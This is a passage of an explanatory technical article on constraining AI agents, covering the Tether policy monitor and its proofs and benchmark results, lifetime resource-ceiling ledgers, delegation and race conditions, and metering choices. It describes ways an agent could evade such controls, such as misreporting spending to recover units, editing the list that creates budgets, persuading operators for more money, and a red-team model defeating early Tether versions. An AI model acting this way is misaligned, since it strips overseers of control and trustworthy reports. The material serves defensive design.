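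However, their own benchmark policy is not an allowlist. It requires four smaller policies with 24 rules in total, and each permits whatever its rules don't mention. Its list of approved hosts also starts as a wildcard that matches every host, although an operator can replace the wildcard for a particular task.

### Proofs about runs of any length

With 24 interacting rules, a reader can't easily tell what the policy guarantees. Tether lets a policy's author describe a bad state and ask whether any sequence of permitted actions can reach it. A language model tries to write a proof or find a counterexample, and Lean checks the result. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for the benchmark policy this way.

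| Invariant | What no permitted run can do |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Bring Secret data into a context that started without any |
| No tainted escalation | Gain administrator rights after reading Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data |
| System integrity | Change a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | Change any protected file outside a cache after reading such data |
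| No exfiltration | Send Secret data beyond local hosts, or Sensitive data beyond local hosts and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | Send data to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | Contact an unlisted host, if the operator has supplied a list |

The invariant about secret access shows how the induction works. Part of it states that T ⊑ Sensitive throughout the run.

- At the start, this is an assumption.
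- Suppose it holds before some action. If the monitor refuses the action, T doesn't change. Only two permitted actions can change T: reading a file and receiving data from the network. The policy permits them only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. The new T is the join of two labels that are each at most Sensitive, so it is at most Sensitive too.

This statement about labels would be too weak on its own. If copying a file didn't also copy its label, the agent could copy a Secret file and read the copy while T remained Public, and the induction above would still hold. Sistla and colleagues therefore also proved that data that was Secret at the start never flows into the context, using a definition of flow that doesn't refer to the labels. This stronger statement would be false under the faulty copy rule.

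Both statements concern abstract actions. If Isolate misses an upload, the monitor cannot refuse it, and no theorem rules this out. The researchers tested the translation instead. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each one using a randomly chosen mechanism, and compared the monitor's decision with the correct one. They also instructed a language model to defeat the system on ten small tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers repaired the gaps.

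### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on two benchmarks that pair ordinary software work with harmful side tasks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration in 88 Linux environments, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in ten environments that imitate live services. The researchers replayed recorded runs, some benign and some containing an attack, step by step and noted whether Tether blocked each one.

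They compared it with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each proposed command. The model was Claude Sonnet 5, first with Auto Mode's default rules and then with the text of Tether's policy added.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 |
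| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

Tether blocked all 344 attack runs and wrongly blocked 74 of the 1,590 benign ones (4.7%). When given the policy text, the language model wrongly blocked fewer benign runs overall (3.5%) but missed 37 attacks. It was inconsistent about hosts outside the permitted list, and it did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either configuration because it received only the command line.

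In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent edited a protected file that its task did not mention, often while installing software. Seven more involved undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 refusals as correct under the policy. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive or secret files, typically because a command opened every file on a disk while searching it. A monitor that tracks only system calls can't distinguish such a search from a deliberate read.

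A false-alarm rate of 4.7% may still be troublesome because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would block that run along with about 47 harmless ones.

The figures also come from a policy fitted to these benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers tried them on benchmark runs and revised the policy until the invariants held and it no longer blocked too many benign runs. They configured each task from the description of its legitimate work, without using the harmful side task. Even so, the results don't show how the same 24 rules would perform on new kinds of work. A test on runs not used in the revisions would be much more informative.

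### Runs outside the test

The 344 attacks are only those that Sistla and colleagues call in scope, meaning that every action in the run took place in the foreground, left a trace, and had a meaning that Tether models. They also excluded runs they could not replay, for example because they could not imitate an outside service. This selection favours Tether in the comparison, because a language model can review any command, including one whose effects Tether doesn't model.

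Tether can at least detect when an agent tries to use background programs or databases. A stricter policy that blocks every such attempt, or asks the user, would intercept another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. But it would stop these runs whether or not they were harmful, and an agent that maintains a database can't do its job if the policy forbids databases.

In a further 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, someone has to judge the content of what the agent wrote, as with malicious code in a permitted file. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all runs or only of those outside the main test. Either way, the perfect score does not cover these runs.

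Sistla and colleagues suggest that a trusted language model could classify such content and report the results to the monitor as abstract actions. The proofs would apply to whatever the classifier reported, but malicious code it labelled harmless would pass.

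## Building a resource ceiling that can be lowered but not raised

Tether keeps no counts, and Dogwood's running totals cover only one session and at most 24 hours. A ceiling on an agent's lifetime resource use needs a ledger that persists across sessions and that the agent can't edit.

### Three rules for the ledger

The ledger stores the ceiling Cₜ, the units used Uₜ and the units reserved for work in progress Rₜ. Three statements have to hold at every step:

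- Uₜ + Rₜ ≤ Cₜ: the units used and reserved never exceed the ceiling.
- Uₜ₊₁ ≥ Uₜ: the units used never fall.
- Cₜ₊₁ ≤ Cₜ: the ceiling never rises.

If Rₜ is never negative, it follows that Uₜ ≤ C₀, so the agent can never use more than the original ceiling. Three operations are enough to run the ledger:

| Operation | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve m units | m ≥ 0 and U + R + m ≤ C | R rises by m |
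| Settle a reservation of m at a cost of a | 0 ≤ a ≤ m | R falls by m and U rises by a |
| Lower the ceiling to c | U + R ≤ c ≤ C | C becomes c |

The proof is again by induction. The reserve operation checks the first statement directly. Settling changes U + R by a − m, which is zero or less, and adds a non-negative amount to U. Lowering C never takes it below U + R, and no operation raises C.

The balance, C − U − R, can still rise. If an agent reserves 12 units for a model call that uses 5, the other 7 return to the balance and the ceiling doesn't change.

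The conditions on signs are easy to forget. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that gives each agent a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed part of its budget to another could end up with more than it started with. The same mistake in the ledger above would let an agent reserve −50 units, then reserve 150 and spend them all. U would be 150 and R would be −50, so their sum would still be 100 and all three statements would hold, even though the agent had spent 50% more than its ceiling. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative.

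### Limits that reset

A limit of 10 units a day allows 3,650 units a year, far more than a total ceiling of 100. The ledger resets U, the units used, to zero every midnight, which breaks the rule that U never falls. The total after n days can reach 10n, which grows without bound, so the earlier proof that an agent stops within a fixed number of actions fails too. An agent can also use 10 units just before midnight and 10 just after, for a total of 20 within an hour.

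A limit that resets still slows an agent down. An agent with a lifetime ceiling of 500 units and a daily limit of 10 needs at least 50 days to reach the ceiling, which gives people time to notice a problem. A per-task limit also resets, because the agent gets a new allowance whenever a person or the agent itself starts a new task.

### One-way limits in older systems

Operating systems have had limits of this kind for decades. A Unix process has a soft limit and a hard limit for resources such as processor time and memory. It can set the soft limit anywhere up to the hard limit. Any process can lower its own hard limit, but only a process with administrator rights can raise one.

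Linux's seccomp filters apply the same rule to system calls. A process can add filters that forbid certain calls, but it can't remove them. If several filters return different results, the kernel applies the most restrictive. OpenBSD's pledge lets a program restrict itself to certain groups of system calls, such as those for reading files. Later calls to pledge can only shrink the set, and the kernel kills a program that makes a system call outside it.

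These limits behave differently when a process starts others. Seccomp filters carry over to child processes and to any new program they run. A pledge doesn't carry over to a new program unless the caller sets separate promises for it. A Unix limit on processor time carries over, but each child gets its own copy. A process limited to 60 seconds can start ten children, and together the eleven processes can use 660 seconds without any of them raising a limit.

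Gas on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, comes closer to a shared ceiling. The sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use and pays for that amount in advance. Each instruction uses a defined amount of gas. When one program calls another, it passes on part of its remaining gas and gets back what the other program doesn't use. If a call runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes the changes that call made but doesn't refund the fee. Enforcing a ceiling with an AI agent's ledger is harder, because a sent email can't be undone and the amount a step will use often isn't known in advance.

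### Dividing a ceiling among agents

An agent can pass on a permission by copying it, since two sub-agents that may both upload to reports.example.org have no more access than their parent. Units don't work this way, because two sub-agents can't both have the last one. Delegation therefore needs a conservation rule. If agent A has a total of T(A) and keeps k(A) for its own use, then

k(A) + Σ T(child) ≤ T(A),

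where the sum covers all of A's children.

Suppose the coding agent has 100 units, keeps 40, and gives 35 to a testing agent and 25 to a writing agent. The writing agent keeps 15 and gives 10 to a helper. The group can spend at most 40 + 35 + 15 + 10 = 100 units. The general proof starts with agents that have no children, which can spend only their own totals. If each child and its descendants together spend at most the child's total, then an agent A and its descendants spend at most k(A) + Σ T(child), which is no more than T(A).

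*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for six resources at once. Its software checks the rule for every parent in a single pass over the planned structure, before any model runs. If agents create child agents as they go, there is no complete plan to check, so the ledger has to check each hand-over when it happens. The ledger records the child's share as reserved by the parent and settles it when the child finishes.

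The framework in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) enforces resource conservation while agents run. The paper cites a team whose two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, producing a $47,000 bill. A contract limits an agent's tokens, calls, time and money, and the agent can issue smaller contracts to others. Unused units return to a pool for the other agents.

They tested this on 50 research topics. Three agents gathered information, analysed it and wrote a report, sharing at most 100,000 tokens. No trial broke the conservation rule, but in one trial an agent allotted 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The rule applied to the tokens allotted to each agent, and the monitor could check actual use against that allotment only between model calls. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a single large call can exceed its budget, because the provider reports the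 total only when the call ends.

In their test on 70 programming problems, limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That drop was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Most of the saving probably came from two changes other than the 50,000-token ceiling. The limited agents had three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts showed how much of their budget was left.

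To keep a single large call from exceeding the ceiling, a system can reserve the most it could use before sending it. *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the maximum number of tokens for the prompt, for the reply, and for both together. Concordat instead limits the next reply to the number of tokens left. That limit doesn't cover a long prompt, so a ledger that counts both prompt and reply tokens has to reserve for both.

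### Two agents and one balance

Sharing a single balance causes a different problem. If two sub-agents share an account with 60 units left and each needs 50, the balance can't cover both.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the balance: 60 | | 60 |
| 2 | | Reads the balance: 60 | 60 |
| 3 | Spends 50 | | 10 |
| 4 | | Spends 50 | −40 |

Both agents checked before spending, and both checks were correct at the time, but the total still exceeded the ceiling by 40. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the order of the steps. A test that runs the agents one after the other would never reveal it.

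One fix is a lock, which lets only one agent use the balance at a time. If A holds the lock from its check until it has recorded what it used, B then reads a balance of 10 and stops. But a model call can take a minute, and B has to wait until it finishes.

Atomic reservation avoids the wait. The ledger checks the balance and deducts the 50 units in one step that nothing can interrupt. A's reservation succeeds, B's fails immediately, and A makes its call without holding up any other agent. If the call uses only 30 units, the ledger returns the other 20, and B can try again to reserve up to 30.

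The engineer can also make sharing impossible by giving each agent its own part of the balance and having the compiler reject any program that copies a part. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, does this in Rust, a language in which passing a value to another function can end the caller's right to use it. A program might contain these lines:

```
let (rest, share) = budget.split(30)?;
start(agent_a, share);
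start(agent_b, share);   // the compiler rejects this line
```

The first call to `start` takes ownership of `share`, so the program can't use it again. The program also can't use `budget` after splitting it, and the type has no copy operation. Types like this are affine, which means a program can use each value at most once. It can also discard a budget unused, which is harmless because that only reduces spending.

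Splitting the balance can block purchases that locks and reservations would allow. If A and B each receive 30 of the 60 units, neither can make a 50-unit purchase, although one of them could with a shared balance.

### Khan's incidents and experiments

Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026 from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. In one, a user lost about $2,150. Khan found no case in which developers prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it. Because Khan searched for budget problems, the collection shows that overruns recur but not how often. Khan also collected 47 related entries, such as requests for a budget feature. Of all 110 entries, Khan classed 11 as problems with delegation to several agents and 27 as retry loops, though a second rater often chose different categories.

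To isolate the race, Khan had three sub-agents make a model call at the same time, with 30 trials of each version. Each call cost 23 units of $0.00001 in most versions, and the software estimated 31 units in advance.

| Version | Budget | Calls per trial | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
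| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The locked Rust version spent only 1 unit because its prompt was much shorter. The split budget of 60 stayed within its limit because nothing ran, since each share of 20 was below the estimate of 31. Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time, so the 30 trials are close to repetitions of one event. They show how the race works but don't measure how often it would occur in practice.

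Three of the other versions, including the ordinary Python program with a lock, stayed within budget and still made calls. The types add protection against a programmer who forgets the lock. Khan translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. There is no race with a single agent, and in Khan's comparison at a limit of two cents, Agent Contracts and a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did just as well as the Rust library.

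This makes affine types a modest addition for most developers. None of the 21 projects uses Rust, and a developer who writes the reservation correctly in Python gets the same result. A compiler that rejects the mistake is more valuable for a team that lets many people or coding agents edit its delegation code.

### How much to reserve

A reservation protects the ceiling only if it is at least as large as the actual cost. Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. It typically reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so some calls had far higher ratios than the rest. A method that adjusts to past calls reduced the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought it close to 1, but added roughly one to two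 seconds to each call.

The unused part of each reservation returns to the budget after the call, but holding it in the meantime limits how many calls can run at once and blocks the last few. In a live test with 40 tasks and a five-cent limit, the software completed 22 tasks and refused the other 18 because it had spent just over four cents and the remainder was too small for another reservation.

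Khan's guarantee doesn't cover reasoning models, which is a large exception because many current models are of this kind. They write hidden text before answering, and providers charge for it. This text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the ordinary output limit doesn't apply to it. Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning and treating the library as a second layer.

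There is also no proof for the compiled program. Khan proves that an abstract model of the budget never exceeds its limit, assuming that estimates are never too low, prices stay fixed, and the provider respects output limits and reports usage truthfully. The Rust compiler separately rejects source code that copies a budget. It is still a conjecture that both results carry over to the compiled program, and Khan estimates that proving it would take about twelve person-months.

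### Checks that come late

Many products check spending only after it has happened. Khan tested five controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent limit, and all five overshot in 30 of 30 trials. Three counted steps or turns, which don't have a fixed price. The other two tracked dollars but checked after each call, so each allowed one call too many. Khan's own library blocked the extra call before it was made and never overshot.

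A periodic check can be much later than one call. According to Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, the company's software may take up to eight hours to act after an agent exceeds its budget, or two hours with a faster option. An agent that uses 100 credits an hour could therefore exceed its limit by 800. If something else holds the agent to at most r credits an hour and the delay is at most d hours, the operator can compensate by cutting off access at

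C − r × d.

For a limit of 10,000 credits, that means acting at 9,200. Unless the rate of credit use is capped, no threshold below the limit is certain to be low enough. Snowflake's budgets also restart every month, so they would not limit lifetime use even if spending were checked promptly.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking the limit before each call, and doing so outside the agent's own loop, where a manipulated prompt can't bypass the check. It suggests enforcing the limit with Cedar policies at the gateway. An atomic ledger has to supply the totals that Cedar compares with the limit.

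### Requests that go unanswered

A reservation has to end somehow, and the obvious rule, returning the units if no reply arrives within a minute, is unsafe. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a limit of two payments and two workers, A and B, that may each make one:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost.
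3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the parent.
4. B receives that unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The ledger balanced at every step, but the workers made three payments. Waiting longer doesn't help the controller, because a missing reply could mean either that the payment never happened or that the reply is late.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep the units reserved until there is evidence. A signed receipt settles the reservation at the actual cost. The units are returned in full only if the gate that makes payments certifies that it never accepted the request and has installed a fence, a rule that makes it refuse the request if it arrives later. If neither kind of evidence ever comes, an administrator can write the units off as spent. Similarly, *Agent libOS* charges the maximum for an uncertain call when it has no better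 measurement. Both systems may therefore charge for work that never happened.

Lost connections also limit how agents can share a resource limit. Suppose two agents lose contact with each other while one unassigned unit remains. If each must be able to spend it without asking anyone, both will spend it when both receive requests, because neither can tell whether the other has received one. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this. Either somebody assigns the unit to one agent in advance, or at least one agent has to wait until the connection returns. A lock doesn't change this, since an agent that can't reach the lock also has to wait.

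The proofs concern an abstract model and rest on nine assumptions, including that every protected action passes through the gate and that no action uses more than its reservation. The researchers also used bounded model checking, which explores every state of a small version of the system, and ran tests that crashed a two-process prototype at awkward moments. These checks caught a deliberately faulty version that returned units after a timeout. A production system would still need a proof that each of its steps matches the model.

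### Who can raise the ceiling

Someone has to set the ceiling, and an operator will sometimes want to raise it to extend a useful run. Whoever can raise it becomes the obvious target. An agent might persuade that person that the job needs more money, or find an administrator's password in a file it is allowed to read.

Raising a ceiling can become routine. Snowflake's documentation, for example, explains how an administrator can restore access to selected users after spending reaches 100% of the budget and cut them off again at 200%. Thresholds can go as high as 500%. This is sensible for a busy season, but the effective ceiling then depends on what the administrator allows.

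The sensitive operation in Khan's library is creating a budget. Any code that can call this operation can give itself a new budget, and the types don't prevent this. Khan restricts the operation to code named in a short list that people can review. A coding agent with permission to edit that list or change the library would escape the limit without breaking any typing rule. Code in other packages that switches off Rust's safety checks could also forge a budget.

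An operator can extend a run without adding an operation that raises C. The operator closes the old ledger and issues a new grant with its own ceiling. The proof still holds for each ledger, and total spending is at most the sum of the grants:

total spent ≤ C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ.

A series of grants doesn't limit total use if software issues a new one whenever the last runs out, like an account with automatic top-ups. A person or a fixed limit on the number of grants has to end the series. In Zhu and Wang's design, the model can't issue grants. It can propose work but can't create, settle or refund units.

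The right to settle matters almost as much as the right to issue. An agent that spends 12 units but reports spending 0 gets all 12 back, and it can repeat this forever without the ceiling changing. Providers can cause the same problem by mistake. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the provider's bills after every third call cut that average to 23%. An engineer can avoid relying on the reports by never returning unused units, but the budget then runs out much sooner.

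### Lowering the ceiling in mid-operation

An operator who sees something suspicious may want to cut the ceiling at once. Suppose the ceiling C is 100, the agent has used U = 40 units, and a payment in progress has reserved R = 30. If the operator asks for a ceiling of 50, the ledger can't simply set C to 50, because U + R is 70 and the payment may already have gone through.

It can lower C to 70 and remember the target of 50. The balance is now zero, so the agent can't start anything new. If the payment settles at 20 units, U becomes 60 and the ledger lowers C to 60. If it settles at 5, U becomes 45 and C drops to 50, leaving 5 units. In general, the ledger sets

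C′ = max(target, U + R)

and repeats this whenever a reservation settles. C′ never exceeds the old ceiling, because neither the target nor U + R does. The ledger has to settle the reservation and lower the ceiling in one atomic step. Otherwise, another request could take the returned units before C falls.

The same applies if the 30 units are a sub-agent's share. The parent can lower the sub-agent's ceiling and recover whatever the sub-agent has neither used nor reserved. If the parent can't reach the sub-agent, the share has to stay reserved. In Zhu and Wang's system, a fence at the gate blocks new requests from using the old share, but requests the gate has already accepted can still finish. The parent can reuse the remaining units only after all of those requests have settled.

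Cancelling a model call early doesn't necessarily save money. Khan notes that when a program cancels a reply partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive. In that case, the ledger should charge the full reservation.

Refusing new requests protects the budget but can leave work half done, like the money transfer that stopped between two accounts. Undoing a step also uses units and can fail, so Zhu and Wang require a separate budget for it. The advance reservation must therefore also cover these undo steps, and the gate should accept only those steps once the ceiling has fallen. Concordat handles a smaller version of this problem by giving every pending tool call a result when a run has no budget left, so that somebody can resume the conversation later.

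A warning before the limit also helps. Linux signals a process when it reaches its soft limit on processor time and kills it only at the hard limit, so a well-written program can save its work in between. AWS recommends slowing an agent down as its daily budget runs low and keeping abrupt cut-offs for runaway sessions. An agent may ignore a warning, so the closing steps still need their own reserved budget.

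The right to lower the ceiling needs some protection too. Lowering it can't cause overspending, but it can stop the agent's work. If the agent itself has that right, an injected instruction could cause it to set its own ceiling to zero. The operator would then have to issue a new grant, because the ceiling can't be raised.

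## Choosing what to meter and how high to set the ceiling

The ledger's rules work for any unit, so the engineer still has to decide what to count. The coding agent's units were arbitrary, one for a read and two for an upload. In a real system, the ceiling applies to a measurable quantity, such as dollars or bytes, and limits only the harms that grow with that quantity.

### What each meter measures

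| Meter | Who supplies the reading | Can the gate check it before use? | What a ceiling limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The provider's bill, or a price list multiplied by usage | Only as a maximum | Financial loss |
| Tokens | The model provider, or the operator's own server | Exactly for the prompt, as a maximum for the reply | How much text the model reads and writes |
| Time | The operator's clock | Yes, by refusing actions after a deadline | How long the agent acts before a person reviews its work |
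| Computation | Counters in the processor, or hours of chip use | As a maximum, if something limits the program's length | Training other models, guessing passwords |
| Memory | The operating system | Yes, at each request | Crashing other programs on the machine |
| Bytes sent | The gate or a network proxy | Yes, once the message is complete | The size of a data leak |
| Processes | The operating system | Yes | Flooding the machine with copies |
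| Accounts | The services that issue them | Yes, if every sign-up passes through the gate | Access that outlasts the run |

Readings from the operator's own machine are usually safer than those from an outside company, because they arrive promptly and don't depend on that company's honesty. Most operators care most about how much money the system spends, but the final figure arrives late and comes from outside.

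Memory and processes need different treatment because a program can give them back. The ledger treats them as reservations and records zero use once they are returned. A ceiling of ten processes therefore limits how many run at once, but an agent can still start a million one after another. To limit the total, the ledger has to record a permanent unit of use for each start.

A ceiling can protect well against one harm but not at all against another. The coding agent can make at most 50 uploads per run. If the gate also limits each upload to 2,000 bytes, a run can leak at most 100,000 bytes. Stealing a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would then take 1.4 million runs, but a password would fit in a single upload.

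### Models without a price

Docker's *Budget*, a page in the documentation for its agent software, shows how a meter can miss what it is meant to count. An operator can set a maximum cost, number of tokens and working time. The software adds the price of each model response to the running cost, but if it has no price for a model, such as one on a private server, the response adds nothing. An agent whose only limit is 50 cents could use such a model indefinitely. The software displays a warning but doesn't stop the run.

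Docker discloses this and explains how to enter a price by hand. An operator can also set a token limit, which doesn't depend on prices. A stricter ledger would block any model without a known price, just as an allowlist blocks any action it doesn't list.

The time limit adds up the time the agents spend working and ignores idle hours, so a session with a ten-minute limit can stay open for a month. This prevents the budget from running out while the user is at lunch, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stops by a particular date. An operator who wants that guarantee needs to set a deadline in ordinary clock time.

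### Bounds proved before the code runs

Khan's library estimates how much to reserve for a model call. For ordinary programs, an engineer can sometimes derive a maximum from the code.

Makers of controllers for cars and aircraft calculate a program's worst-case execution time, because a late brake command is useless. The analysis finds the possible paths through the program, determines the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to find the slowest time for each piece of code. It then computes the slowest complete path. If preparation takes 200 processor cycles and a loop then repeats at most 100 times, taking at most 50 cycles each time, the total is at most 5,200 cycles. The result holds only for the processor in the model. If several programs share the processor's memory caches, the worst case may be so far above the typical case that reserving time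 for it wastes most of the budget.

Language models are well suited to this kind of calculation. A network that uses all its parameters for every token performs about two operations per parameter per token, plus some work that grows with the length of the text. With 70 billion parameters and a limit of 1,000 output tokens, writing the reply takes at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, regardless of its content, not counting that extra work.

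For loops whose steps vary in cost, adding up the worst case of each step can give a needlessly high answer. Suppose the coding agent writes this script:

```
for each file:
    read it and queue a short report      # 1 unit
    if it is the last file in its folder:
        upload every queued report        # 2 units each
        empty the queue
```

The tenth file could trigger ten uploads, and in general the k-th file could trigger k. If every file did so, n files would use

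n + 2(1 + 2 + … + n) = n² + 2n units,

so the gate could approve at most nine files under a ceiling of 100. But this counts the same reports repeatedly, because the script uploads each report only once.

Amortized resource analysis avoids the double counting by charging for the upload in advance. Each file brings 3 units: one pays for the read, and the other two stay with the report until the script uploads it. Let S be the units used, q the number of reports in the queue and k the number of files read. Then

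S + 2q = 3k

throughout the run. At the start, both sides are zero. Reading a file raises S, q and k by one each, which adds 3 to both sides. Uploading the queue adds 2q to S and sets q to zero, so the left side doesn't change. Since q is never negative, the script uses at most 3n units for n files, and the gate can approve 33 files instead of nine. Tools can find such proofs automatically by attaching an unknown number of units to each piece of data and solving the resulting inequalities.

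Linux already rejects eBPF programs that it can't bound. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A program that ran forever there could freeze the machine, so a verifier checks each one before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the code and tracks the range of values each variable can hold. If it processes a million instructions without completing the check, it rejects the program, even if the program would have finished running.

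A proved bound can still be too high to be useful. Linux gives eBPF programs a function that repeats a piece of code up to about eight million times, and nesting one such loop inside another allows roughly 70 trillion repetitions.

A gate could treat an agent's scripts the same way, by reserving the proved maximum for each script and refusing any script without one. This doesn't work for the agent's own loop, where the model's output at each turn determines whether the loop continues, so the ceiling has to limit the loop.

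### One cheap message

Critics of resource limits object that harm isn't proportional to resources. A short email can ruin someone's reputation, and one command can erase a database. Let c be the least that any permitted action uses, and h the most harm that any permitted action can do. If the harms simply add up, then

total harm ≤ (C / c) × h.

The ceiling C limits only the number of actions, so the allowlist has to limit h. If the allowlist permits even one catastrophic action, no ceiling high enough to be useful makes the total acceptable.

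An engineer can respond by metering actions according to the harm they could do instead of the resources they use. For example, a read might use 1 unit and a message to every customer 100, so an agent with 100 units could send one such message and do nothing else. Setting a separate limit for each resource or type of action achieves much the same thing more flexibly. An agent might then be allowed a million tokens but only one mass message. Either way, someone has to estimate the most harm each action can do. This is feasible for a payment with a maximum amount, but there is no comparable figure for the harm a persuasive lie can do.

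The inequality also helps to set the ceiling. If an operator can tolerate losing $500 and the gate limits each payment to $50, the ceiling should be at most ten payments. If past runs show that the job needs thirty, the operator can lower the limit on each payment, or issue several grants and have a person review the work between them. Raising the ceiling to thirty without either change would allow a loss of up to $1,500.

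### Charging for reasoning

One informal proposal would make reasoning itself consume resources by using linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises. An ordinary proof can use the premise "I have a dollar" twice and conclude that I can buy two one-dollar coffees, but a proof in linear logic can use it only once. Before each action, an AI system built on this logic would spend resource units criticising the action and would have to prove that it is allowed.

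The proposal includes a theorem of "monotonic safety". If D(R) is the set of actions the system can derive with resources R, then

D(R) ⊆ D(R′) whenever R ≤ R′.

The set therefore shrinks as resources run down, provided a proof may leave some of them unused. Strict linear logic requires a proof to use everything, so an extra dollar could invalidate a proof. Khan's budgets avoid this problem because they follow an affine rule, which allows a program to discard what it doesn't need.

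The theorem is only weakly connected to harm. The worst action in the smaller set can't be worse than the worst action in the larger one, but it may be the same action. Lowering the ceiling may even make the outcome worse. Suppose backing up a folder uses 5 units and deleting it uses 1. With a ceiling of 10, the system can back up the folder before deleting it, but with a ceiling of 3 it can only delete it. Compulsory criticism doesn't reliably prevent this, because the proposal bases the amount of criticism on an action's complexity, and deletion is simple.

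The proposal also claims that finite resources limit total harm. Its proof assumes that the harm from each action is bounded by a function of the resources the action uses, which is false if the objection about messages that use few resources is right. In any case, a language model doesn't choose its words by constructing proofs in linear logic. A token ceiling outside the model already meters reasoning, and it works on existing models.

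### What the same money buys later

A ceiling set in dollars can loosen as AI gets cheaper, even if no one raises it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. That figure covers models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. At that rate, $100 would buy after two years what cost $2,500 to $10,000 at the start.

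The rate at which costs fell varied greatly with the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7 for the lowest. A single average could badly understate how quickly the strongest capabilities become affordable.

The cost of running the newest models, however, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year as they grew larger and wrote longer reasoning. A fixed spending ceiling therefore allows less use of the newest models but more use at last year's level of performance. It also slows improvement somewhat. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA-Diamond fixed, scores improved at about half the usual rate, though the effect was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

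Metering computation instead of money removes only part of the drift. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, Gundlach and colleagues still found a threefold improvement each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses 3.22 for the yearly factor, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That figure comes from work by Gundlach's group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

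Legal thresholds for training have the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and that hardware at the same price improves about 1.3-fold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, then two years after a model is trained with 10²⁵ operations, a developer can match it with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

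The natural remedy is to lower the ceiling over time:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ,

where t is the number of years and g is the yearly improvement. Software can do this automatically without endangering the proof, because the ledger allows the ceiling to fall. With g between 5 and 10, a $100 ceiling falls to between $10 and $20 after one year and to between $1 and $4 after two.

Choosing g is harder. Over two years, the interval from 1.54 to 6.75 compounds to between 2.4 and 46. A ceiling that falls too quickly will stop useful work, especially if the job needs the newest and most expensive models. It would be better for the operator to remeasure each year what the activity the ceiling is meant to prevent costs on the cheapest current models, and set the ceiling below that amount.

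None of this matters much for a task that lasts an hour, but it does for a limit someone set in a configuration file three years ago. Limits on the number of actions, such as 50 uploads, are more stable because they don't depend on prices, although a more capable agent may do more with each action.

### Resources that no ledger counts

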